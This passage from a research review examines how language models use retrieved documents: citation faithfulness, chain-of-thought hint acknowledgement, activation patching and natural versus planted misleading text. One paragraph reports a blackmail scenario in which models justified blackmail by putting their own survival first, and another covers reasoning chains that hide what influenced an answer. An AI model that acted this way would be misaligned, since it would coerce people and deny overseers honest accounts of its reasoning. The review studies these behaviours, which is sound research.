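Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This figure comes from prompts with planted text, so the share in ordinary use could be much lower or higher. It also covers only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. If the model never cited the altered document in the other cases, the rate would be 36% to 40% of all altered prompts.

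The original test's main omission was a control with no planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one and subtracted its citation rate from the rate with planted words. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate is zero because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model gives the same answer again since it always picks its most likely next token. For documents from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2%.

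The control changes the result for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, Qwen cited the altered document in 79% to 90% of cases. It had cited these documents in 100% of cases before the planting, because they were chosen for having been cited. The 11% to 20% in the table counts only citations attached to the planted statement. Wallat and colleagues also looked for the particular statement, so citations elsewhere in the answer need not explain their 55%. The two studies differ in the model, the prompt and the cases counted, any of which could contribute to the gap.

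It is also debatable what a moved citation shows. The original source remained in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from there and then cited the wrong document. That wouldn't be evidence that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead cite the altered passage because it now contains the words of the claim. This justifies the citation better when those words form a complete statement than when they are a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the". They did not check by hand how often each explanation applies.

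For the same reasons, their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions is too strong. They showed that planted text can move about one citation in seven. Some of those citations may have been faithful before the planting, and the figure may also leave out unfaithful citations that didn't move.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The agents' rates ranged from 1.6 points below the original model's to 4.3 points above it. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3 points for one agent on one dataset. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents had to answer from five fixed passages, whereas in normal use they run their own searches.

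### Explanations in the chain of thought

A chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the responses that the hint had influenced, compared with 39% in an earlier study. The paper attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The measured rate therefore depends a good deal on how researchers write the hints and judge the responses.

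A reasoning chain can also state a reason that had little effect on the decision. In the blackmail scenario from *Thought Branches*, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Deleting such a sentence once is a weak test because the model may express the same idea later, just as it may answer from memory when a document is deleted. *Thought Branches* therefore had the model rewrite the chain repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. For statements about survival, this took only about one to four attempts, and the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Statements that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

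### Measurements inside the model

Some researchers look for reliance in a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. Yeh and Li recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. They compared prompts with no document, a relevant document, a random one, and a distracting one on a similar topic that didn't help. They plotted the states using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states differ most.

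Random documents moved the final state far from its position with no document, and larger shifts came with more refusals. Relevant documents barely moved it, even for hard questions. In Llama4-17B, prompts with random documents had separated from the others by layer 23, while relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35. These layers show roughly where the model begins to process a useless document differently from a useful one, which answers alone do not show.

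Yeh and Li infer from small shifts in the model's internal state that relevant documents mostly confirm what a model knows and often fail to influence it on hard questions. The shifts are weak evidence for the claim about hard questions, which are defined as those the model answers incorrectly without a document. Gemma answered 65.2% of hard TriviaQA questions correctly when given a relevant document, so the documents must have influenced most of its answers to these questions even though its internal state hardly changed.

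There are two likely reasons. First, the largest differences between the states probably reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline, and the difference between answering 1911 and answering 1921 could be much smaller. Second, the last prompt token directly determines only the first token of the response. The model can attend to the document again when generating each later token, and Yeh and Li did not examine those later tokens.

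Changing the internal values gives stronger evidence than comparing them. *Activation patching*, the method that Kang and colleagues used on reasoning steps, does this by copying some internal values from one run into another. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used it to study when Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. One prompt contained a relevant sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other contained an irrelevant one. They measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

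score = (patched run − irrelevant run) ÷ (relevant run − irrelevant run)

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for a citation, and 0 means that they had no effect.

The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" is the same in both prompts, but copying the values at the word "Uganda" between the prompts was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one that already appeared in the document. The values at the answer were not among those with the largest effect. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may compute whether to cite in parallel with the answer. In support of this, amplifying the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers.

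However, they did not trace how the model produced the answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, which makes a matching name the most obvious difference between the prompts. A sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether a matching name alone triggers a citation. The main experiments also used one small model with one document at a time.

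Patching can also test whether a document's content affects the answer. Farahani and Johansson replaced the true answer in ATLAS's context with a false one, then copied internal values from that run into a run with the true context. Copying the values at the false answer's tokens shifted the model most towards that answer. The subject's name and the words describing the relation, such as "capital of", mattered more for whether the model treated the context as relevant. Patching comes closer to direct evidence that a model uses its context than any comparison of answers, but the main experiments used simple template sentences and questions that ATLAS could already answer.

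It is also unclear how well such maps apply to other prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues describe work on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In that work, heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. A head that seems responsible for using documents in one experiment may therefore have a different role in another.

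### From artificial edits to real errors

Changing only one year in a document makes it easy to see what caused a new answer, but few real documents have such isolated errors. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs of fact-checked claims and passages, with most of the passages found by automatic web search. About half of the passages took no clear position on the claim or lacked the information to settle it. Most artificial tests leave out such passages because each document is written to support or contradict a particular answer.

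Hagström and colleagues compared these passages with two artificial datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, the second of which includes passages written by language models. They measured how far each passage moved the probabilities of "true", "false" and "none" in the direction it supported. On the artificial datasets, supporting passages had a large effect, but contradicting passages often moved the two models tested in the opposite direction to the one the passage supported. With real passages, the supporting effect was smaller and such reversals were rare. The artificial tests therefore exaggerated both the models' use of context and their resistance to it.

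Knowledge conflicts were also less common with real passages. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book answer conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71% of the contradicting passages in ConflictQA and 58% of the supporting passages from the web. The 58% is probably higher than the rate for everyday questions, because fact-checkers tend to pick disputed claims.

How convincing the false text is may matter as much as what it claims. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results. Models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time in a 2021 study that swapped names in passages, but followed the context 96% of the time in a 2024 study that used fluent, coherent counter-evidence. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, though the models also differed. If it is right, swapping names may underestimate how often a well-written false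 article would change the answer.

Naturally occurring text can also mislead a model without stating anything false. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a model rejected a true claim about 2010 because a post described the situation when COVID began. Inserting a wrong date would not test whether the model notices that two accurate statements are about different years.

But tests with natural documents have their own selection problems. Zeng and colleagues collected Reddit posts about 2,648 claims and labelled a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. On average, their eight models scored 65.0% with no documents and 36.5% with only misleading posts. The relative drop averages 43.5% across all eight models. The paper reports 46.5%, which matches the average without the smallest model. A large drop is unsurprising because the researchers chose these posts for their effect on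 a language model.

When given the five posts that an ordinary retriever ranked highest, the models lost an average of only 4.6 points, even though those five included at least one misleading post for 44.8% of the claims. o4-mini lost 0.5 points, which is too small a loss to distinguish from chance. These smaller losses better indicate how retrieval from this collection would affect the models in practice, but Reddit posts about politics are an unusually poor source.
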